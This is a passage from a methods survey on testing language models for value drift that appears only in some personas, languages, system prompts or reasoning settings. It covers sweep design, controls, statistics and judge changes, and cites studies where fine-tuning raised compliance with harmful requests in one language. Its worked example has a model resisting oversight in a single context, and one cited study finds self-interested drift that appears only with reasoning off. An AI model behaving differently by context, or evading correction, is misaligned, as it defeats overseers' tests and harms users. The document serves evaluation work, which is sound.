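The direct evidence of drift in a single language concerns refusals more than values. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in one of nine languages, then tested them with harmful requests in English and in the training language. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. After training in languages other than English, the same model generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English, so an English-only test would have suggested that it had become safer.

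The pattern depends on the model. Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant in English whichever language the researchers used for training, but its compliance in the training language rose in only about half the cases. Some of the increases may reflect better language skills, because most models initially complied less often in other languages than in English, and a model that barely understands a request can't give a very harmful answer. The study tested each model only in English and its training language, so it can't show whether training in Portuguese, for example, changed answers in Hindi.

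The best example of a persona-specific change in a commercial product is a verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the rise in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins and other creatures to a reward that favoured answers containing them. The reward was meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's system prompt, which asked for playful language, explains some of that difference.

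OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Whether this counts as conditional drift depends on whether one measures relative or absolute change. If mentions per 10,000 answers double from 80 to 160 with the prompt and from 1 to 2 without it, the relative change is the same, but the absolute increases are 80 and 1. A tester comparing checkpoints should say which measure she is using.

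The persona study by Costa and Vicente comes closest to a broad comparison of values before and after training. But its main results combine all the personas, so they don't show whether values changed in only some of them. Ratings also became less repeatable after training on insecure code, which would make such differences harder to detect. After this training, GPT-4o's repeated ratings differed by at least four points on the five-point range for 109 of the 3,000 pairs of persona and question, compared with none before training and two after training on secure code.

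### Several rounds of self-training

There is even less evidence from repeated rounds of training. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as sycophancy or contempt for people, then trained each generation on the previous one's outputs. When every round started again from the original model, the trait usually stayed level or faded. In one set of 270 trials, which trained models on documents written by their predecessors, the trait grew in only 12.

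The trait grew much more reliably when each round of DPO continued from the previous round's weights and treated the latest model's answers as the preferred ones. This arrangement resembles the earlier example of a preference that gains two points per round. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented the growth. The researchers judged each trait from 12 questions without varying the persona or language, so they could not have seen a trait that grew in only one context.

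*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety declined in every model it tested after training on self-generated data, and that the decline built up as training continued. This is less reassuring than the result from Roe and colleagues, but they tested whether an implanted trait gets stronger, while this study tested whether existing safety training wears away. It too reports overall safety without separating contexts.

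No published study appears to measure a model's values separately in each persona, language or system prompt over several rounds of self-training. The goblin case comes closest, because OpenAI tracked the habit with and without the persona and found that answers reused as training data helped spread it.

### How often ordinary training does this

These experiments show that a model can pass general tests and still behave badly in a context that those tests leave out. Their misalignment rates don't estimate how often conditional drift occurs in ordinary training, because the researchers chose how much harmful data to include and then tested with cues they knew were in it. They also used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, whereas commercial developers combine several methods and use far more varied data.

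Ordinary training creates links between incidental cues and behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several of these links in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. The model sometimes writes unrequested code when a question uses formal words such as "elucidate", because 85 per cent of that word's uses in its training data come from one coding dataset. About 250 examples taught it to reject false claims about inventors, but it also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when the question had the same form. These false denials became less common when the researchers trained models with fewer of those examples, or with added examples of true claims.

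The Tülu developers didn't intend to produce these failures, so the failures are better evidence about ordinary training than results from poisoned training recipes are. However, the failures are mistakes about when to write code or contradict a user, not changes in priorities such as honesty or family duty. Murray and colleagues found similar failures in commercial models from four companies, but they used a tool that searches for prompts likely to cause them, so their failure rates don't apply to typical use.

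Evidence is mixed on how much preference optimisation changes a model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets these values and that preference optimisation on widely used datasets then changes them little or not at all, because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express similar values. When the researchers built pairs of answers whose values differed more, the model's values did change. In Olmo, direct preference optimisation (DPO) was one of the two stages that changed values most, so the effect of a stage depends on its data as well as its method.

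Both studies describe values overall. To learn how often ordinary training changes values in only some contexts, researchers would have to run the same sweep on each checkpoint of a normally trained model such as Olmo.

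## Choosing which combinations to run and which controls to add

A sweep that will run on every checkpoint has to be small enough to repeat and broad enough to include the contexts where values change. Before seeing any results, the tester should list the context dimensions, choose levels for each, decide which combinations to run and how many times to ask each question, add controls, and write down how she will treat missing answers. If she decides later, she may unknowingly make the choices that produce a striking result.

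Suppose she works for the model's developer, and the relocation company is one of many operators that use the model. She varies the persona, the language, the system prompt and whether the model reasons before it answers. Each operator's system prompt comes with its own task, such as a customer chat or a newsletter, so she treats prompt and task as one dimension, which means she can't separate their effects. She keeps everything else fixed, including the temperature and the conversation history, and records those settings.

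### Three sources of levels

The first source of personas, languages and system prompts is real deployments. A developer can take the most common ones from its usage records, and an outside tester can use published system prompts and products she has access to. Testing with these shows what most users receive.

The second source of levels is settings that earlier studies found to change a model's values, such as a persona that names a value, a moderate political portrait or a vlog script. Running these levels also shows whether the test is sensitive enough to detect such changes.

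The third source is the model's training data. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and the prompts in a dataset often share a topic, a format or a turn of phrase. The model can learn to associate the behaviour with that shared feature, as it did with the fish recipes and the code template. Testers who work only from usage records and earlier studies would miss most of these features.

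In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, Murray and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the prompts used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics datasets. About 65 per cent of that dataset's answers used a Python algebra library that the finished model can't run. When they added LaTeX to other problems without changing their content, Tülu used the library 50 per cent more often, and its accuracy fell because it often made up incorrect output for the library. They also gave logic problems the layout of Tülu's data-extraction exercises, with headings such as "Context:". Tülu's answers became 70 per cent shorter and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent, while Qwen2, a model from another developer, hardly changed.

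A feature that is rare in the training data can still affect a model's behavior. Only 220 of Tülu's 940,000 training prompts taught it who its developer was, but it sometimes attributed other companies' models to that developer too.

To find such features, Murray and colleagues had a language model describe each training prompt in ten short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and sorted the phrases into 25,000 groups. A tester can look for groups whose prompts come almost entirely from one dataset, then read that dataset's answers to see which behaviour the feature might trigger. She can then add the feature as a level by presenting the value questions in the same form, for example with the promotion dilemma under a "Context:" heading or after a system prompt that recurs in the data.

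Each dimension needs a plain level, such as no persona. For example, a set of twelve personas might consist of no persona, the six personas most common in real use, two that state a value and three from the training data.

### Which combinations to run

With 12 personas, 8 languages, 10 system prompts and 2 reasoning settings, the full grid has 1,920 cells. If she asks 40 questions five times each, every cell needs 200 answers. The table compares five designs by how many of the 356 pairs of levels they cover. A pair is two levels from different dimensions, such as the nurse persona and Arabic.

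| Design | Cells | Answers per checkpoint | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 29 | 5,800 | 90 |
| Random cells | 120 | 24,000 | about 270 |
| Pairwise covering array | 120 | 24,000 | 356 |
| Three-way covering array | 960 | 192,000 | 356 |
| Full grid | 1,920 | 384,000 | 356 |

Changing one thing at a time gives a clean comparison with the plain prompt, but it never tests the nurse persona in Arabic. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured what such a design can miss in models that answer questions about images. It altered the image, the wording of the question or both. Two Qwen models answered several hundred questions correctly under all 40 single changes, but got between 26 and 29 per cent of those questions wrong under at least one of 400 combined changes. They failed fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests, so an average score would have hidden the problem.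 The percentages don't carry over to values, because these were factual questions with blurred photographs and typing errors, but a persona and a language could also cause a failure together that neither causes alone.

A *covering array* is a set of cells in which every pair of levels from different factors appears together at least once. It can be very small because each cell covers several pairs at once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives six tests that cover every pair of settings for ten on-off switches, which have 1,024 possible combinations.

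The minimum size depends on the two dimensions with the most levels, as Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. Each cell has only one persona and one system prompt, so covering their 120 pairs takes at least 120 cells. In this example 120 are also enough, and the tester can build the array by hand:

1. Draw a table with a row for each persona and a column for each system prompt. Each of its 120 squares is a cell.
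2. Write the eight languages along the first row in order, starting again after the eighth. Start each later row one language further on. Every row and every column then contains all eight languages.
3. Give each square one of the two reasoning settings, so that every persona, system prompt and language occurs with both.

She can also make one of the squares the plain prompt. Swapping the names of two levels throughout a dimension doesn't change which pairs the array covers, so she can pick any square and swap names until all its levels are plain.

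A ninth and tenth language could be added without increasing the minimum number of cells, because every row already has ten cells to fill, but each language would then get fewer answers. A thirteenth persona would add ten cells.

Choosing 120 cells at random takes less planning but would miss about a quarter of the pairs, including about 43 of the 120 pairs of persona and system prompt. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, reports that random sets need two to nearly five times as many tests as a covering array to include every pair.

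Some combinations make no sense. For example, a system prompt that requires answers in English can't be paired with the other seven languages. If the tester simply deletes those cells, some other pairs may go untested. Kuhn and colleagues recommend giving the forbidden combinations to the software that generates the array, so that it covers the remaining pairs in other cells. In their example, with 72 combinations of computer settings, ruling out one web browser on two operating systems reduced the array from ten tests to nine. Forbidden pairs make it much harder to find the smallest possible array, according to Serra and colleagues, but a few extra cells are acceptable.

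### What the smaller design loses

The pairwise array needs a sixteenth as many answers as the full grid, but its 120 cells can include only 120 of the 960 combinations of persona, language and system prompt (12 × 10 × 8). If the model's values change only when it answers as a nurse in Arabic under the relocation company's prompt, the array has a one-in-eight chance of including that combination. Covering all 960 combinations takes at least 960 cells, half of the full grid. A second pairwise array with the languages arranged differently can double the number of three-way combinations covered and needs only another 24,000 answers.

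Nobody seems to have measured how often a change in values requires three or more conditions, so it is unclear how much pairwise tests would miss. The case for pairwise testing comes from ordinary software. Qin and colleagues cite studies in which pairwise tests could detect over 70 per cent of faults, and three-way tests about 90 per cent. Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise tests may miss 10 to 40 per cent of faults or more. But a faulty program fails every time the conditions that trigger the fault occur, whereas a model's values may shift by only a few points and in only some of its answers.

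The evidence from AI models is less encouraging for pairwise arrays. With 25 combined tests per question, Wan and Wang found that pairwise arrays caught 53 to 57 per cent of the Qwen questions that failed under at least one of the 400 combinations. Starting with the strongest changes caught 65 to 68 per cent, and starting with the combinations that had most often made other models fail caught about 80 per cent. However, of the questions that passed all 25 combinations of the strongest image change with the strongest wording change, 11 to 14 per cent failed under a milder combination.

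A tester who has swept earlier models can add the combinations where those models' values shifted most. She should still run the full array, because past results can't reveal a trigger that new training has created. Building such a record from scratch also takes many calls. Wan and Wang put the number at 62,000 to 154,000 for a record of the same model.

The array also gives less precise results for each pair. In the full grid, the nurse persona and the relocation prompt occur together in 16 cells, with 3,200 answers. In the array they occur together in only one cell, with 200 answers, so a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about 7 points instead of 2. That cell also has only one language and one reasoning setting. If the language is Hindi, the tester can't tell whether an unusual result comes from the pair or from Hindi. Averages for a single level are much more reliable, since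 each persona appears in ten cells, with 2,000 answers in total.

No design, not even the full grid, can reveal a trigger that isn't among its levels, so part of the money saved by running the array is better spent searching for new levels.

### A second stage around suspicious results

The first stage shows which combinations to examine more closely. For example, the combination of the nurse persona, Arabic, the relocation prompt and reasoning switched on would merit a closer look if the model recommended staying with the father 30 percentage points more often than the average effects of those four settings would predict.

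The tester first runs the same cell again. The most extreme of 120 results is probably partly due to chance, so she should estimate the size of the shift from the new answers alone. She also reruns some cells that looked normal to see how often their results change. When Wan and Wang did this, about 90 per cent of the failures recurred, while only 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of the matched passes turned into failures. They always used the model's most probable next word, so answers sampled at an ordinary temperature will be less repeatable.

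If the shift remains, she tests which levels are needed to produce it. She sets each of the four dimensions to either its suspicious level or its plain one, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells. Collecting 20 answers to each of the 40 questions in every cell takes 12,800 answers. If the shift appears in the four cells that contain both the nurse and the relocation prompt, and in none of the other twelve, that pair causes it and the language doesn't matter.

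Software testers can find the combination that causes a failure by elimination. Kuhn and colleagues list the combinations that occur in failing tests but in no passing test, one of which must be the cause. Their method assumes that the same input always produces the same output. A language model can answer the same prompt differently, so the tester has to compare rates over many answers instead of relying on a single pass or failure.

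A researcher may be able to predict the results of some untested combinations. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tested image and text classifiers under one or two changes at a time and trained a second model to predict the results of three or four. This cut the number of runs by 60 to 80 per cent, and the second model's average predictions were off by less than 7 per cent. The paper also describes a way to check whether two changes act independently. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time under one change and 80 per cent under another, it should be right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the time under both. A result well away from 72 per cent means that the changes interact.

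Prediction is riskier in a test of values. The classifiers were tested on changes that vary in strength, such as blur, but personas such as nurse and soldier have no such order. A trigger that needs three conditions also has no effect in tests of one or two, so no method could predict it from those tests. The tester can use predictions to decide which combinations to run next, but she shouldn't report them as results.

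She then tries neighbouring levels, such as a doctor in place of the nurse, and rewords the prompts. Murray and colleagues wrote 20 new versions of each prompt that had produced a failure and collected 100 answers to each version. The failure rates fell only slightly, so the original wording wasn't the main cause.

The same researchers' search tool can find levels that nobody listed. It starts from the features they extracted from Tülu's training prompts. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 100 for a particular fault. Features that occur in the highest-scoring prompts become more likely in the next round. The tool works on models whose training data is secret, as long as the tester has a set of features to start from. To test values, she would have the judge score how far an answer departs from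 the model's usual priorities. She can then add any feature the tool finds to the list of levels for the next sweep.

### Controls within the sweep

An unusual result can come from chance, the wording, prompt length or the order of the answer options, and each needs its own control.

**Repeats in the same cell** show how much answers vary when nothing changes. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, describing the user as one of 100 different people. It then repeated one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food, 100 times with the same described user. In 20 of the models, the answers differed more in meaning between users than between repeats. Without the repeats, a tester might have attributed the other five models' ordinary variation to the users' descriptions. Only 14 models varied more between users when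 the researchers instead compared which people and organisations the answers named.

The study measured facts, not values, and its control covered one user and one topic. The personality tests with personas of a monk and a person with schizophrenia showed that some personas make a model's answers more variable than others do, so a single baseline could mislead. In the example, the tester should repeat at least 12 cells, one for each persona, on a different day, which adds 2,400 answers. Comparisons between checkpoints also need their own null tests.

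**Paraphrases** show how much of an effect comes from the wording. The tester runs the same 12 cells again with the persona, system prompt and questions reworded, which produces another 2,400 answers. She has already repeated these cells, so she can subtract the variation between repeats from the variation between wordings. Translated questions also need separate checks.

**A neutral prompt of equal length** shows whether any long instruction would have the same effect. The study of political system prompts used the portrait of a reflective person for this purpose. The neutral text should match the real system prompt in length and layout but contain nothing that bears on the values under test, such as a description of how to format dates and addresses. Any text may have some effect, so two different neutral prompts are better than one. Running both in all eight languages, without a persona,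 takes 16 cells and 3,200 answers.

**Reversed answer order** requires no extra runs. A model that tends to pick option A may do so more strongly in one language than in another, which could look like a difference in values. The tester should therefore balance the order within every cell. With five answers per question, she can use the original order three times and the reverse twice for half of the questions, then do the opposite for the other half. Each cell then has 100 answers in each order, and she can report the two sets separately.

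Together, the controls add 8,000 answers to the 24,000 in the array, and the total still costs only a twelfth as much as the full grid. She should run all the cells in random order, so that a change in the company's servers halfway through doesn't affect only some languages or personas.

### Rules for missing answers

Some answers will be missing, usually more in some cells than in others. The tester needs to distinguish between the reasons answers are missing, because a refusal, unlike a server error, is something the model did.

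| What comes back | How to record it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | Technical failure | Retry up to three times, then report it |
| Text that is cut off or matches no option | Unreadable | Count it and don't retry |
| A refusal to answer | Refusal | Count it and don't retry |
| "Equal" or "depends" | Neutral answer | Treat it as a valid answer |
| A clear choice in the wrong language | Valid answer | Keep it and mark the language |

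Retrying unreadable answers until they become readable would distort the result. For example, if the model tends to run past the length limit in Hindi when it discusses both sides of a question, retrying until it gives a short answer would select the occasions when it took a firm position. If many answers are unreadable, the tester should raise the limit or fix the format in every cell, then rerun the sweep. The tester should also check empty replies, because a company's safety filter may have removed the answer, which counts as a refusal by the product even if the model complied.

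An answer's form and content also need separate scores. Wan and Wang first counted an answer as correct only if it had the right meaning and followed the instruction to be brief. When they scored meaning alone, the share of questions that still failed after passing the 25 strongest combinations stayed about the same, at 11 to 15 per cent, so the failures were not just due to long answers.

Averaging results across topics also requires choosing how to weight them. Banyas and colleagues weighted each topic by the number of pairs of answers they could compare. A topic with 100 answers has 4,950 pairs and one with 50 answers has 1,225, so losing half of the answers removes about three quarters of the weight. This gives more influence to the topics with the most evidence. In a test of values, however, a model may refuse most often on the topics where its values are most in doubt, and the average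 would then mostly describe the easy topics. Weighting all topics equally, and reporting the number of missing answers for each, avoids this.

Finally, the tester sets a minimum for each cell, such as at least three usable answers to at least 30 of the 40 questions. She treats a cell that falls short as unmeasured and reports its refusal rate as the result. When she compares two cells, she uses only the questions with enough usable answers in both. Otherwise, she could mistake a difference in which questions the model answered for a difference in its values. She also calculates how much the result would change if every refusal were counted as an answer on one side or the other, as with Mistral's votes in Romansh. If the difference between the cells disappears within that range, she can report a change in refusals but not in values.

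## Comparing checkpoints to find changes confined to some contexts

The tester now has a sweep small enough to run on every checkpoint. To look for value drift, she runs it on two checkpoints and subtracts the earlier results from the later ones. The average difference over all cells measures only the overall change in the model's values. To find conditional drift, she has to compare the change in each cell with the change in the others.

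### Each cell against the average change

For a cell c, let Y₁(c) be the result at the earlier checkpoint and Y₂(c) the result at the later one. The change in that cell, and its departure from the average change, are

Δ(c) = Y₂(c) − Y₁(c)

δ(c) = Δ(c) − mean Δ

where mean Δ is the average of Δ over all cells. Suppose the tester measures how often a model accepts oversight, meaning that it lets its operator stop or modify it, in 20 equally weighted contexts.

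| | Before | After | Δ (points) | δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 19 contexts | 90% | 91% | +1 | +1.05 |
| The remaining context | 90% | 70% | −20 | −19.95 |
| Average of all 20 | 90% | 89.95% | −0.05 | 0 |

The average falls by 0.05 points, even though in one context the model now resists oversight three times as often as before. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same problem in simulated monitoring of a chatbot's quality. When a mild decline affected only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, but one that tracked each topic separately did.

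Whether chance could explain the 20-point fall depends on the number of answers. If a share p of n independent answers accept oversight, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. With 200 answers at each checkpoint, the standard error of the fall is

√(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 points, so the fall is 5.2 standard errors. Twenty contexts give twenty chances of a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by 20, which raises the requirement from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. The fall easily passes.

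The 200 answers are rarely independent. The design above collects five answers to each of 40 questions, and a model that accepts oversight on a question once will probably do so again, so a repeat adds less information than a new question. If this dependence triples the variance, the standard error grows by a factor of √3 to 6.7 points, and the same fall is only 2.98 standard errors, just too small to pass.

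The tester should always report Δ along with δ. If ten of the 20 contexts fell by 20 points and the other ten stayed the same, mean Δ would be −10, so the unchanged contexts would have a δ of +10 and appear to have improved. She should also allow for different starting points. A fall from 95 to 85 per cent triples the rate of resistance, from 5 to 15 per cent, while a fall from 50 to 40 raises it by only a fifth. In log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], the first change is three times as large as the second. If a cell stands out in percentage points but not in log-odds, its starting point may be the reason.

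### What changes at each stage of training

*Value Drifts* introduced two measures of change within a training stage. The researchers asked small Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics, five times at each checkpoint. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. *Drift magnitude* is how much the average probability of one of these stances changes between the start and end of the stage. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before that average comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

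When a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Most of that change came in the first tenth of the fine-tuning (a drift time of 0.09). Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions, instead raised support for immigration by 0.15. This matches the training data, in which 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

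Results like these support the study's conclusion that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values. There is weaker evidence for its other conclusion, that ordinary preference optimisation hardly changes them. On abortion, three methods of preference optimisation changed no probability by more than 0.13, but on climate change, two of them raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, more than Alpaca had on immigration. The short drift times in this stage are also weak evidence, because a probability that hardly moves is close to its extreme from the start. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most safety-related properties in Gemini similarly seem to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't extend the claim to other models.

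Refusals complicate the comparison between stages in the Olmo-3 study, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* The researchers ranked 265 values using 43,960 questions that each set one value against another. They gave every value a refusal score, the share of its top-rated sample answers that were refusals. Many commercial models' value rankings correlated strongly with these scores, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A model can therefore appear to rank intellectual property highly, for example, only because it refuses many kinds of requests.

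In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter version of the study, Sun, Conmy and Engels used only the training data to predict how DPO would change Olmo's values. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. But most of the actual change came from Olmo refusing less, and the researchers think their method was probably predicting this drop in refusals. Ai2, which makes Olmo, also reports that preference training made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions within a fictional story.

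The full study therefore includes a second set of questions that models are unlikely to refuse. Changes in value scores on this set still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly. This suggests that training shifts a broad group of safety-related values together, even in answers that contain no refusals.

Neither *Value Drifts* nor the Olmo study varied personas, languages or system prompts, so they show when values change but not whether they change in every context. In a sweep, the refusal problem could look like conditional drift. If training makes a model refuse less often in Arabic, dozens of values may appear to shift at once in the Arabic cells. The tester can check this by recalculating δ using only the questions the model answered at both checkpoints. If δ disappears, she has evidence only that refusals changed.

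### Calibrating the test

A tester also needs to know how small a change her test can detect. Kaplan measured this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) by testing unchanged models against themselves and then causing drift of known strength.

He fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. Between versions, he changed only the dose, meaning the share of questions with subtly harmful answers. He then asked the models 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether a model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't need, and 30 about accepting oversight. He asked each question in six wordings, and also gave the models 35 harmful requests. Another language model classified every reply as aligned or not.

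Kaplan measured drift against a version trained only on correct advice, because any fine-tuning can change a model. In Llama, training on correct advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

As a null test, each version answered everything twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

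**Sources of noise.** When the classifier scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time. The classifier accounted for 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in a comparison, and the models' randomness accounted for 73 to 96 per cent, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would. Repeated wordings multiplied the variance by up to three, the factor in the example above.

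A judge's consistent errors can make a real change look smaller, even when the same judge scores both versions. Kaplan argues that the judge's biases cancel out in this case, which is true when nothing has changed. But his classifier for medical advice detected only 77 per cent of answers known to be harmful. A classifier with that detection rate and no false alarms would measure a rise in harmful answers from 0 to 50 per cent as a rise from 0 to 38.5 per cent.

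The **smallest detectable change** is 2.8 standard errors, which the test would detect 80 per cent of the time. For self-interest, it was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering, because nearly all its answers were aligned. It was about 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions.

**Bounds on undetected change.** When a test finds no significant drift, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 per cent confidence interval. Qwen without reasoning fell by 4.7 points at a 25 per cent dose, which was not significant. The interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3, so the data could not rule out a fall of 9 points.

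### Drift that reasoning conceals

The table shows the change in aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the version trained on correct advice.

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

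At a 75 per cent dose, the same weights behave almost normally with reasoning on and much worse with it off. This is conditional drift, with the reasoning setting as the context. The average fall across the two settings is 15.8 points, which is too large for reasoning on and too small for reasoning off.

Answers with reasoning start closer to 100 per cent, which could explain part of the difference but can't explain most of it. With reasoning off, the aligned share fell from 87.8 to about 57.4 per cent. The same shift in log-odds would have taken the reasoning-on share from 96.6 to about 84 per cent, a fall of 12 points, whereas the actual fall was 1.2 points.

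Kaplan suggests two other explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's earlier safety training influence the answer. Limiting the reasoning to 256 tokens still removed about four fifths of the drift at the 75 per cent dose. Meaningless filler of the same length removed about 45 per cent as much drift as real reasoning, though this estimate is less certain. Misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in fewer than 2 per cent of replies, so Qwen's answers rarely seemed to conceal misaligned reasoning.

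The study used two small models, mostly with one training run per dose, and did not vary persona or language. The reasoning-on versions also ran on different servers from their reference version, but an unchanged model's results varied by only up to about 3 points between servers, far too little to explain the 29-point gap. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a tester should include both settings in every checkpoint sweep.

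### Running the comparison

1. Freeze the questions, translations, judge, prompt template and sampling settings.
2. Run both checkpoints on the same servers, and run the earlier one twice as a null test.
3. Subtract the answers question by question within each cell, then calculate Δ and δ.
4. Correct for the number of cells.
5. Test the flagged cells again with new questions.
6. Compare the new checkpoint with the first one as well as the last one.

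**Pairing by question** removes the variation that comes from some questions scoring higher than others at both checkpoints. For each of the 40 questions in a cell, the tester subtracts the earlier result from the later one. She averages the 40 differences and divides their standard deviation by √40 to get the standard error. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the standard error is about 4. Repeating a question makes its difference more precise, but the number of questions is still 40. Because every cell uses the same questions, she can estimate the uncertainty in δ by resampling whole questions, with replacement, and recalculating all the cells each time.

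False alarms increase with the number of cells. If nothing had changed, about six of the 120 cells in the array would still pass an uncorrected 5 per cent threshold. With a standard error of 3 points, the largest of the 120 differences would typically be about 8 points by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction prevents most false alarms, but here it would require a difference of 3.5 standard errors, so it could miss moderate drift.

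The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged cells that are false alarms. For each cell, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. She then sorts the cells from smallest p-value to largest. For a 10 per cent rate, she compares the first p-value with 0.1 × 1/120, the second with 0.1 × 2/120, and so on. She finds the last p-value below its threshold and flags that cell and every cell before it. Some false alarms are acceptable because she will retest the flagged cells. She should also apply the procedure to the null test, where it should flag few cells or none.

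**New questions** show whether the drift extends beyond the items that revealed it. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour. The average fell by only 2.6 points, within the noise, but self-interest fell by about 18. Because he had chosen to study self-interest further on the basis of that large fall, he wrote new questions for it, and the fall on those was 12 points. The tester should estimate the size of the drift from the new answers alone, as she does when she reruns a suspicious cell in a single sweep.

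### Keeping the first checkpoint

Small shifts can add up over several rounds, as in the earlier example of a preference that gains two points per round. If the tester allows a change of up to 5 points per round, a 2-point fall in acceptance of oversight would pass each time. Comparing each checkpoint with the first would show a total fall of 6 points by the third round, which exceeds the limit.

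In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem, which they called *bio-creep*, a term from drug testing. They simulated a series of software updates that each made one of two accuracy measures 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, with the measure that got worse alternating from one update to the next. An approval rule that compared each update only with the last approved version let both measures fall well below their starting points.

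Comparing updates only with the original version also fails. In a second simulation, the software improved and then got worse, and this rule allowed it to lose most of its gains. Feng and colleagues had better results when each update had to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version. For a large sweep, comparing each checkpoint with only the first and previous ones requires fewer comparisons, but it can miss a slow loss after an improvement. If acceptance rises by 10 points and then falls by 2 in each of five rounds, the final checkpoint matches the first and is only 2 points below the previous one. Adding the best earlier checkpoint to the comparison solves this.

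A cell may have changed by more than the limit even if the test does not flag it. With a standard error of 3 points, a 90 per cent confidence interval extends 4.9 points in each direction, so the tester can show that a cell has stayed within 5 points only if its measured change is close to zero. She should mark the other unflagged cells as undetermined. She can then ask more questions in the cells that matter most, or combine cells that share a persona or a language.

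False alarms also accumulate over rounds. At a 5 per cent risk per round, the chance of at least one in 20 rounds is 64 per cent. Feng and colleagues limit this by dividing a fixed total risk of error among the tests within a time window. They acknowledge that their rules can't keep errors low indefinitely without greatly reducing the average performance of the approved versions, and suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years.

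### Changes in the judge or the prompt template

The tester keeps the same version of the judge because a new version can score the same answers very differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared two successive versions of Mistral-Small on the same proposals. Switching versions replaced 59 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent, and the new version gave 93 per cent of all proposals the same score. A newer judge isn't necessarily better, either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested upgrades in two families of judge and found a reliable improvement in only one, between the two smallest Qwen3 models.

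Companies can update a judge without announcing it. Li detects this with *anchors*, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge regularly rescores them, and because the answers never change, only a change in the judge can shift their scores. The method detected a change of judge version in all 60 trial runs. In a sweep, the anchors should include every language and persona, since an update could affect the judge's scores only in Hindi, for example. If the old judge is no longer available, the tester can use the new one to rescore the saved answers from every checkpoint.

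A *prompt template* is the layout that turns a conversation into the text a model receives, including hidden markers for each speaker's turn. It can greatly affect the results of training. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, 2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones on harmless data, with or without these markers. On one benchmark, a small Gemma model complied with 16 per cent of harmful requests before training, 19 per cent after training without the markers and 51 per cent after training with them.

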